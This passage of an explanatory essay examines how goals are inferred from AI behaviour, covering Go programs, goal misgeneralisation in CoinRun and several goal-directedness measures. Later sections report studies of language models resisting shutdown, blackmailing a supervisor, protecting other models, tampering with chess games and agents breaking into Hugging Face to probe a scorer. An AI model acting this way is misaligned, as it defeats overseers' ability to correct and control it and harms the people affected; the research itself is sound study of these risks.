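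This is the risky choice in the table's second row, but not a pure case. A heavy defeat is bad for the margin too, so many of these moves must have been mistakes under either goal. An observer looking only at the results would have seen a weak player trying to win. The direction of the mistakes suggests otherwise, because a player who wants to win has no reason to keep turning down narrow wins. Pasqualini and colleagues say only that one may argue that the training caused this style. Wins also had some influence on the program, since the researchers kept a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the old one.

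KataGo uses the score both to learn and to choose moves. Wu trained its network to forecast the final margin and the owner of each point on the board, as well as the result, because this speeds up learning. If KataGo loses a game by misjudging one corner, the errors in its ownership forecasts are concentrated there, while the result shows only that it lost. Forecasting the score does not by itself make a program favour moves that increase it, but the score also has a minor role in KataGo's choice of moves. According to Pasqualini and colleagues, KataGo maximises a weighted sum of the chance of winning and the average of a nonlinear function of the score difference. "KataGo's goal is to win" is therefore a slight simplification, though a good one for the endgames that Husna and Müller tested.

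### Counting the positions where the goals disagree

Suppose an observer takes 1,000 positions from a program's games and works out the best move in each for both goals. The goals agree in 950 positions and disagree in 50. In those 50, the program made the win-maximising move 45 times and the margin-maximising move 5 times. Assume that a player with either goal makes the move that suits it 90% of the time and the rival move 10% of the time. Then

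probability of these choices if the goal is to win = 0.9⁴⁵ × 0.1⁵

probability of these choices if the goal is the margin = 0.1⁴⁵ × 0.9⁵

Dividing the first by the second gives 9⁴⁵/9⁵ = 9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 × 10³⁸. Each win-maximising move is nine times as likely if the goal is to win, and each of the five exceptions cancels one of the 45.

The other 950 positions don't help the observer choose between the goals. In each of them, the same move is best under both goals and the error rate is the same, so whatever the program did is equally likely under either. A million more positions of this kind would show that the program plays well, but would still not help the observer choose.

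Nobody should take a figure like 10³⁸ literally, because the chance that one of the assumptions behind it is wrong is much greater than one in 10³⁸. With an error rate of 40%, each move would count for a factor of 1.5 instead of 9, and the total would be 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but KataGo's repeated misjudgements of rings were not.

A large ratio also gives no evidence about goals that the observer left out. Suppose the five exceptions were exactly the positions in which the margin-maximising move reduced the chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The program's actual move would then be the best one in all 50 positions under a third goal, which puts most of its weight on winning and a little on points. The program's choices would be 9⁵, or 59,049, times as likely under this mixed goal as under winning alone. An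 observer who chose the weight on points after seeing the exceptions should discount that figure. They could then look for new positions in which the two goals lead to different moves.

The choice of positions therefore matters more than their number. If the first 1,000 positions all came from close games, the observer could start the program from positions where one side is 40 points ahead.

### What AlphaZero's moves can never settle

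Some pairs of goals, such as "win" and "win by legal play", have the same best move in every position AlphaZero could meet. A player with only the first goal might distract its opponent or interfere with the clock, if it could. But AlphaZero can only place a stone on a legal point or pass. Each of its moves is equally likely under both goals, so watching any number of its games, against any opponents, leaves an observer's odds between the two goals unchanged.

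In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) discuss a distinction that Amin and Singh drew for inverse reinforcement learning. An ambiguity between two reward functions is *representational* if they always rank policies identically, as when one is double the other. It is *experimental* if the situations observed so far do not distinguish them but others would. The ambiguity between winning and winning legally is representational for AlphaZero and experimental for a system that can also break the rules.

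Giving AlphaZero more actions would not settle the question. Somebody would have to add outputs to its network and train it to use them, and the resulting program's choices would depend on that training, so they would not reveal a preference that AlphaZero already had. It seems better to say that the question has no answer for AlphaZero than to credit it with respect for rules it could never break.

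Language-model agents often have a wider choice of actions than AlphaZero. In 2025 the AI safety organisation Palisade Research reported that some agents, when told to win at chess against a strong engine, tampered with the game. This is evidence that those agents' goal was not "win by legal play", provided they understood that the task excluded tampering.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained systems in environments where two goals lead to the same behaviour, then tested them where the goals lead to different behaviour. The environments were simple video games with randomly generated levels. The table lists the main tests.

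| Game | Constant feature of training | Change in the test | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is in a random place | Usually went to the end and ignored the coin |
| CoinRun, second test | A solid wall stands at the end | The system can pass through the wall | Went through it all 114 times it got there |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the corner |
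| Maze with coloured objects | The target is a yellow line | The maze contains a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 cases) |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the first test the system still avoided the obstacles competently, but it headed for the place where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays capable in a new environment but earns little reward because its behavioural objective is not the one that training rewarded.

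A system that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player would hit an invisible coin. Even the system that had only seen coins at the end of a level beat this baseline, which might suggest a slight preference for coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, measured a 3.63% advantage in a standard system and offers a simpler explanation for it. The system may just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which presumably gives it more chances to run into a coin by accident.

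The maze with coloured objects also needs a baseline. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that even a system moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is poor evidence of a goal. Which object the system chooses is better evidence, and 89% is well above the roughly 50% expected from random movement. The later study measured preference and capability separately, and used small mazes of a fixed size without dead ends so that the objects would differ only in colour and shape.

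Training rewarded both goals equally, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze, so it isn't obvious that the system did anything wrong. The system has the wrong goal only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things.

Ruling out the coin as the goal in CoinRun still leaves several possibilities, including reaching the wall and moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two by letting the system pass through the wall. A system that wanted to be at the wall should have stayed there or come back, but this one always kept going. They do not claim to have excluded every other objective. (Whether "move right" and "get past the end of the level" are even two different goals is doubtful if, as some philosophers argue, nothing determines how finely one should describe a goal.)

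The result is more surprising because the component that chooses the moves, the *actor*, learned from the estimates of another component, the *critic*, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current screen. The critic gave the highest value to screens in which the player had reached the wall but not yet passed it. Whether a coin was visible did not noticeably affect its estimates. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

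Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the system much more likely to pursue it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the CoinRun experiment with the same basic result, then trained a system with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. That system found coins anywhere. Training a system to pursue the cheese was harder. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and enlarged the region step by step, but the system kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

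The 2% of levels with a randomly placed coin separate the two goals during training, as the 50 positions do for someone observing a Go player. Only in these levels does heading for the coin earn more reward than heading for the end. Without them, both goals earn the same reward, and the system learns whichever is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a substitute goal when that goal uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended one. In the game with keys and chests, for instance, the system gets a reward only for opening a chest, but it comes across keys more often on the way.

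### A different goal or a missing skill

The earlier objection that one can redescribe any failure of skill as success at another goal also applies to these experiments. Perhaps the CoinRun system never learned to find coins, and a system that keeps falling into lava is skilled at reaching it.

Such a redescription is always possible, but it may not predict anything further. If somebody moves the lava to the other side of the level, a system that wants to reach lava should take a detour to reach it, while a clumsy system would fall in less often. The CoinRun system passes the corresponding test for the goal of reaching the end of the level, because it gets there in levels it has never seen, past enemies in new places.

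Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation for a small grid. They compared two explanations of each route, one in which the player was heading for some square of the grid and one in which it followed an arbitrary policy with no destination. They calculated how likely the route was under each explanation and used the results to find the probability that the player had a destination.

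| Behaviour after the change | Probability that the player has a destination |
|---|---|
| Always reaches the goal, wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal was in training | 0.9999 |
| Has memorised a route and gets stuck from a new starting point | 0.0674 |

The calculation separates a wrong goal from a lost skill only relative to a list of goals, which here contained one goal for each square. If the list also included "repeat the memorised moves", the stuck player would count as pursuing that goal perfectly. The reason for leaving it off is that, by Campolo's measure, such a goal is no shorter to describe than the moves themselves. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a sensible range of goals is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

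Some failures involve both a wrong goal and a lack of skill. The system trained on keys and chests sometimes detected the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. A goal of collecting keys explains this only if we also assume that the system could not tell a picture of a key from a key in the maze. Explaining KataGo's lost rings likewise requires both a goal and a misjudgement.

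### Why some language models resisted shutdown

A current dispute about language models involves the same kind of evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models prevented the shutdown and carried on. They may have been trying to preserve themselves, or to finish the problems the user had told them to solve. Either goal would give a model reason to avoid shutdown here.

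In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports how often the 13 models in Palisade's paper resisted shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions made clear that it should comply even if shutdown interfered with the current task, but in only 2% when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

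Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar experiment, mainly with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. They changed the instructions and counted how often the model complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
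| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and the user will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team also tested o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, with the instructions in the last three rows, and both complied in all 500 runs of each. These figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's, because the team counted any immediate action other than complying as a failure, even if the model only looked around first, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance. The clearer instructions also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing as accepting shutdown.

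The last two rows separate the goals best. If Gemini valued its survival above its instructions, it should have resisted when the user planned to wipe it. If it valued survival even slightly and had no competing instruction, it might have resisted after finishing the problems, whereas a model whose only goal was to finish them would have had no reason to. The team concluded that the original resistance came from ambiguous instructions, since the user had set two tasks without making clear which came first.

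The team did not claim to have excluded a desire for self-preservation, since a mild one could give way to clear instructions. Gemini may also have doubted that the threat was real. Its written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle in 33% of the failures to comply in the first row and 89% of those in the second. A model that wants to survive but believes it is only taking a test sees no real threat to resist, so full compliance is weaker evidence against self-preservation than it looks.

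The press sometimes attributed the survival explanation to Palisade. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) reported that, according to Palisade, models "may be developing a form of 'survival drive'". One of Palisade's researchers later replied that they had never claimed this. They agreed with the DeepMind team that something like a drive to complete the task explained much of the resistance. They disagreed that clearer instructions always remove it, since some models still resisted when told that shutdown had the highest priority. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up, it worked less well than theirs.

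The Palisade researcher added that there are so many possible instructions that someone who searches long enough can find a wording that removes almost any behaviour. It therefore matters how hard each side had to search, and Palisade found the resistance on about its second attempt. The researcher also thought that nobody yet knows how to use examples of a behaviour to explain why it happens.

Critics of the DeepMind team accepted the figures but rejected the word "ambiguity". They thought the models had inferred that they couldn't finish a task after being shut down, and had acted on that inference. Avoiding shutdown would then be an *instrumental goal*, one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. Since avoiding shutdown helps with nearly any task, the critics expect the behaviour to reappear wherever nobody has forbidden it. A member of the team replied that the source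 of the underlying goal matters a great deal. A user who supplies the goal can also supply limits that override it, but instructions may not be enough if the model has a goal of its own that persists between conversations.

The two sides largely agree about the motive in this experiment but disagree about how reassuring it is. The resistance rates for Gemini, o3 and GPT-5 fit a goal of completing the task much better than an overriding goal of survival. Grok 4 is harder to explain. It still resisted shutdown 67% of the time after the user had said what to do if shutdown and the task conflicted, so ambiguity about that conflict cannot fully explain its behaviour. It may just have given the task more weight than the other models did. Testing Grok 4 with a shutdown that comes after the task would help to check this, but the DeepMind team did not run that test.

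A scenario that Anthropic tested in 2025 is better evidence for self-preservation. The company gave models access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and when their replacement would have the same goals. This blackmail is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. But some models reasoned that their removal would be bad for the company, and others distrusted the description of the replacement. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

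Later work has not settled the matter. Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks Palisade's results are weak evidence about dangerous situations. They come from a single task in which nothing serious was at stake, and the resistance that survived instructions to comply was largely confined to one of the 13 models. Fortune (2026) reported research at the University of California in which models acted to prevent the shutdown of *other* models. The researchers suggested several motives, including imitation of the way people protect one another, a general aversion to harming other agents, and "something resembling AI solidarity". These motives would be hard to tell apart without testing situations where, for example, protecting one model requires harming another.

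Investigators of a real incident had to choose between motives in the same way. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR analysed this material largely with AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator who summarised the report under the same title, says that the agents gave this reason most often, though some were looking for solutions to their own tasks. Either aim could have led to the same break-in, so the judgement depends heavily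 on whether the agents' written reasoning reflected their actual motives.

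## Measuring how strongly behaviour is directed at a goal

Comparing rival goals shows which one fits the behaviour best, but the best may still fit badly. Even if a player moves at random, its past moves will fit some goal better than others. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures of *goal-directedness*, the degree to which behaviour is aimed at a goal. Any sensible measure should give AlphaZero a high score for winning at Go and a random player a score near zero. The right score for a beginner who is trying hard to win is less clear, because the moves may not show whether the player lacks the aim or only the skill.

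### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into two competing hypotheses about a system. Either it is an *agent*, which has a goal and mostly acts well in pursuit of it, or it is a *device*, which responds to its inputs by rules. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

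The test of this method used an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the model, an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. It makes a best move towards it with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε between 0 and 1, so the observer doesn't need to know the agent's skill. A device has a rule for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. There are 24 combinations and four possible moves, which gives 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, sets of rules. Devices may also depart from their rules at random.

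The table gives the *surprise* of each route under each of the two hypotheses. Surprise is the natural logarithm of one divided by the route's probability under that hypothesis. The hypothesis that gives a route the lower surprise explains it better.

| Behaviour | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
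| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

For the route with a change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without goal-switching, the surprise under the agent explanation was 92.1, and the device would have been the better explanation.

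The method classifies a clumsy agent as an agent, so to that extent it separates aim from skill. But the odds it produces don't measure the strength of the aim. The odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to one for the direct route and 98,000 to one for the clumsy one, presumably because the clumsy route was longer and harder to reproduce with simple rules.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without search. Like a device, it only reacts to the position, but a description of its reactions would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. Describing it as wanting to win at Go is far shorter. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues place it on the borderline between device and agent.

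The result depends heavily on which devices the observer considers. Suppose they include every computer program, with shorter programs more probable. Some of those programs plan for a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the system plays. (Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity uses the same kind of bound.) Penalising slow programs loosens the limit, but the penalty doesn't apply to the agent hypothesis's planning, so almost anything may look like an agent unless the observer adds a penalty for goals too. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions, and call the probability subjective.

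### Closeness to what training could produce

Shimi argued that AlphaGo keeps its goal even when it loses to AlphaZero, and wanted a measure that allows a system to be bad at achieving its goal. The measure proposed in *Focus* treats a goal as a set of states.

1. Give a reward of 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning on this reward could produce, including those from the middle of training.
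3. Find the distance between the system's policy and the nearest policy in the collection. For policies without randomness, this can be the number of situations in which they choose different actions.

The smaller the distance, the greater the system's *focus* on the goal. A weak policy from early in training has as much focus as a strong one, because both are in the collection.

It is hard to decide how much training to require before it may stop. If no training is required, the result can be the starting policy, which could be anything, so every policy counts as fully focused on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the value of every state at least once. One commenter replied that this is too strict for Go if the program updates each position separately, because a program that had visited every position would be extremely strong. If the program uses a neural network,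 the condition is too weak, because a single update can change the values of nearly all positions. Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement for it.

Choosing the learning algorithm is similarly difficult. "All reinforcement learning methods" is not a well-defined collection, and it might include a method that outputs a particular policy when given a certain goal and learns normally otherwise. Shimi considered using just one standard method, SARSA. In its simplest form, SARSA keeps a separate value for each action in each state, so what it learns in one state does not affect its choices in others. Another commenter objected that policies trained this way would not generalise, and generalising is a large part of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

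Focus is also highest for trivial goals, such as the one that contains all states, and Shimi notes that adding states to a goal never reduces the focus on it. Shimi's remedy is to give less weight to larger goals. A reader proposed specifying the goal in many environments and taking the lowest focus across them. A system that fetches bananas would then score badly on "fetch bananas or win at chess" because some environments would have no bananas but offer a checkmate in one move. Shimi liked the idea but did not see how it solved the problem, since a larger goal would still never score lower than a smaller one inside it.

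The reader's proposal helps with a case like CoinRun. The system that later ran past the coin was trained on a reward for reaching it, so by definition it is fully focused on the coin in the training levels. Its focus would drop only in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

Even then, the distance between two policies may be small although the agents have different goals. One commenter imagined a row of squares on which an agent can either move forward or return to the start. One agent wants to reach the tenth square and another the eleventh. They choose differently only on the tenth square, so in a very long row each counts, by this measure, as almost fully focused on the other's goal. Shimi replied that perhaps behaviour cannot distinguish the two goals, but an observer could distinguish them by putting both agents on the tenth square. The distance is small because it gives every situation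 equal weight, although most situations provide no evidence about which goal an agent has.

### How well a goal predicts the moves

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps. They get predictions from a goal by finding the most random policy that achieves each possible average reward. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), because entropy measures randomness.

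If the agent can see the current state, these are the noisily rational policies of the exponential formula, one for each skill level β, so the measure is

MEG(μ, R) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log P_β(a|s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here μ is the observed policy, R the reward function that expresses the goal, and n the number of available actions. P_β(a|s) is the probability that a player with goal R and skill β takes action a in state s. The sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and E is the average over episodes played by μ. The first logarithm shows how well the goal predicts each action, and the second shows how well a random guess does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

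In a task with several steps, the value of an action also has to allow for later choices, which are noisy too:

Q_β(s,a) = E[ r + (1/β) · log Σ_b exp(β·Q_β(s′,b)) ]

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. For a very large β, the second term is just the value of the best next action.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. This mouse scores 0.19 nats for the goal of getting the cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

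The same calculation applies to the Go player with β = 4 who chooses among moves A, B and C, which win with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The average logarithm of the player's choice probabilities, weighted by how often the player chooses each move, is −0.66. A random guess gives each move a probability of 1/3, the logarithm of which is −1.10. The player's score is the difference, 0.44, out of a possible 1.10. The table shows some other players' scores for the goal of winning.

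| Player | Chooses A, B, C | Score for winning, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random (β = 0) | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0 |
| Wants to win, β = 1 | 45.7%, 33.8%, 20.5% | 0.05 |
| Wants to win, β = 4 | 74.5%, 22.4%, 3.0% | 0.44 |
| Wants to win, β = 20 | 99.8%, 0.2%, under 0.1% | 1.08 |
| Wants to win but misjudges the position | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.02 |
| Wants to lose, β = 4 | 3.5%, 11.5%, 85.0% | 0.60 |

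The players with β of 1, 4 and 20 have the same goal and differ only in skill, but their scores range from 0.05 to 1.08, so MEG does not separate aim from skill. It is better understood as a measure of how much evidence the behaviour provides for the goal, as MacDermott and colleagues also interpret it. After 100 choices of this kind, the β = 4 player's moves would typically favour the goal of winning over random play by about 10¹⁹ to one, and the β = 1 player's by only about 135 to one. The weaker player may be trying just as hard, but an observer would need to watch for longer to be equally sure that it is trying to win.

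The player who misjudges the position is completely consistent but scores only 0.02 for the goal of winning, because no skill level makes B the most likely move for someone who wants to win. The same player would score the full 1.10 for a goal that swaps the values of A and B. The same would happen to KataGo in positions where it repeatedly misjudges a ring of stones.

### A player who tries to lose

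The last row of the table looks absurd, because the player who wants to lose scores higher for winning than the player with β = 4 who wants to win. The reason is that MEG allows β to be negative. With β at −4, the goal of winning predicts exactly the moves of somebody who wants to lose. (The score is higher because C is much worse than the other two moves, whereas A and B are fairly close together, so a player who wants to lose is easier to predict.)

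MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that minimises a reward can score as high as one that maximises it. They consider this reasonable for a measure of how unlikely it is that the result came about by accident, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a system is aiming at. A reward function and its negative always have the same score, so MEG alone cannot distinguish a system that aims to win from one that aims to lose.

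They mention the simple remedy of making the score negative if the policy earns less than random play would. The player who wants to lose wins 19% of the time and a random player 53%, so the score for winning becomes −0.60, and the score for losing stays at 0.60. Another remedy is to forbid negative values of β. The best fit for this player's moves would then be β = 0, and the score for winning would be 0. Either way, the observer assumes that agents do better than chance at what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the moves alone cannot justify that assumption.

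### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Multiplying a reward function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, provably leaves the goal-directedness score unchanged. A player therefore gets the same score whether a win is worth 1 or 1,000.

The score lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores 0, and a policy gets the maximum if it is the only optimal one (or the only worst one). The maximum grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each, so a higher total in Go than in tic-tac-toe is not evidence of a stronger aim. One choice among the 362 outputs of AlphaZero's network can contribute up to 5.9 nats, compared with 2.2 for the opening move in tic-tac-toe.

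A system also scores 0 for any goal that its actions cannot affect. If every policy earns the same average reward, the most random policy that earns it chooses actions uniformly, which predicts the system's actions no better than chance. AlphaZero therefore scores 0 for the goal that the board should have 361 intersections.

Another theorem is that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one, provided that the observer uses the best-fitting reward function for each. MacDermott and colleagues call such earlier outcomes *pseudo-terminal goals*, because a rational agent pursues them just as if it wanted them for their own sake. AlphaZero's moves affect who wins only through the final position on the board, so some goal about final positions must predict its moves at least as well as any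 goal about the result alone.

### Scores in CliffWorld

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent an extra square upwards. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

To calculate MEG, the researchers start with a value of β and compare the average reward of the observed policy with that of the model player. They raise β if the observed policy earns more and lower it if it earns less, which always leads to the best β. When they do not know the goal, they represent the reward function with a small neural network and adjust that as well. This search can get stuck on a reward function that is not the best, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

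One experiment mixed optimal behaviour with random moves. Another kept the behaviour optimal but made the task easier by enlarging the goal to two, three or four squares.

| Policy | Score for the task's own reward | Score for the best reward function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
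| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% random | 0.008 | 0.09 |

As expected, the score falls towards zero as the policy becomes more random. But the drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is large for a policy that departs from the best move only one time in ten (assuming that both experiments used the same reward). The likely cause is that the score models the player as noisily rational. Such a player rarely makes a very bad mistake, whereas this policy is just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. Fitting the steps off the cliff requires a low β, which then predicts the good moves poorly. The score in this case therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a policy makes as well as their number.

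The score also tends to fall as the task gets easier, though it rises slightly between three squares and four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that a policy aims at it. The score for the best reward function stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A goal that covers only those squares predicts the policy's moves better than the larger goal the designers rewarded.

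MEG measures goal-directedness only in situations where the observer has watched the system. In CoinRun's training levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would predict a system's moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score again after changing the environment, but leave this to future work. They also note that MEG can't be calculated from records of behaviour alone, because it requires running different policies in the environment. They add that the calculation may be infeasible for large problems. For AlphaZero, the calculation would require values for the possible moves in Go, which nobody can work out exactly.

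### Whether language models use the skills they have

A measure that separates aim from skill needs some independent information about skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, get it by testing a model on the components of a task before testing it on the whole. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

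where each result is an average. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%.

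| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them |
| Cognitive effort | Say how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Also build the two towers, although 20% of actions go wrong and 20% of replies contain irrelevant text from Wikipedia |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance |

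For information gathering, the relevant ability is estimating the height of a block, which the researchers tested separately. They then simulated a player with that ability. In each simulation, they added an error to every block's true height, drawing the errors from those the model made in the separate test. The simulated player picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights, and the researchers recorded the true height of the resulting tower. The average over 10,000 simulations is the result expected if the model fully uses its abilities.

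Suppose the blocks are 9.7, 9.4 and 6.2 cm high. Choosing two at random gives an average tower of 16.9 cm. If the simulated player averages 18.8 cm and the model 17.9 cm, the model scores 1.03/1.93, or 0.53. The model achieves only about half the improvement over chance that its measuring ability allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on information gathering and the combined task was small enough to be due to chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take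 more measurements, then built a worse tower than it could have without taking them.

The scores can be higher or lower than performance alone would suggest. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high scores on it because their abilities were limited. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to order but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. A test of whether models rebuild a tower that keeps falling gave a similar ranking, except for the Gemini models.

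Longer conversations were not the main cause of the models' weaker performance, though length did affect Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the researchers led the Gemini models through all the components in a single conversation, the models usually did better than when they had to organise the task themselves.

Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The model did a little better at gathering information when encouraged and worse when discouraged, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, it performed far below what its abilities allowed. They tried this on only one model and one task.

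The method separates aim from skill better than MEG does, but it relies on the models using their full ability in the separate tests. If a model underperforms there too, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. They assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, which is plausible and fits the drop in the number of measurements. The method also needs a task with natural components and a model that understands how to combine them. In three of the four tasks, the models needed a hint that their first idea for the towers might not be the best.

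A model can also score low for reasons other than weak motivation. Training may have taught it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and it may be pursuing that goal very persistently. Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and they acknowledge that such background goals could conflict with the instructed goal.

All eight models are now old, and the researchers could not test reasoning models properly because these often made up the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests a somewhat newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but compares it with an optimal policy without adjusting for its ability. The model had to cross grids of different sizes to reach a goal square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell as the grids got larger and had more walls, but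 this could be due to either weaker pursuit of the goal or limited skill. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which changes neither the goal nor the difficulty, made no significant difference.

In a more informative test from the same paper, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. General clumsiness would not explain why the mistakes tended to lead toward the key. The model may have had a slight tendency to collect keys, or it may not have distinguished a useless key from a useful one.

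### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and another equally legitimate model may give the same system a different score. They mainly criticise MEG, arguing that its definition is too permissive because it seems to count any agent as directed at anything outside its influence. Their examples are a mouse without cheese, a stone that cannot move, and a black hole that the mouse always ends up in.

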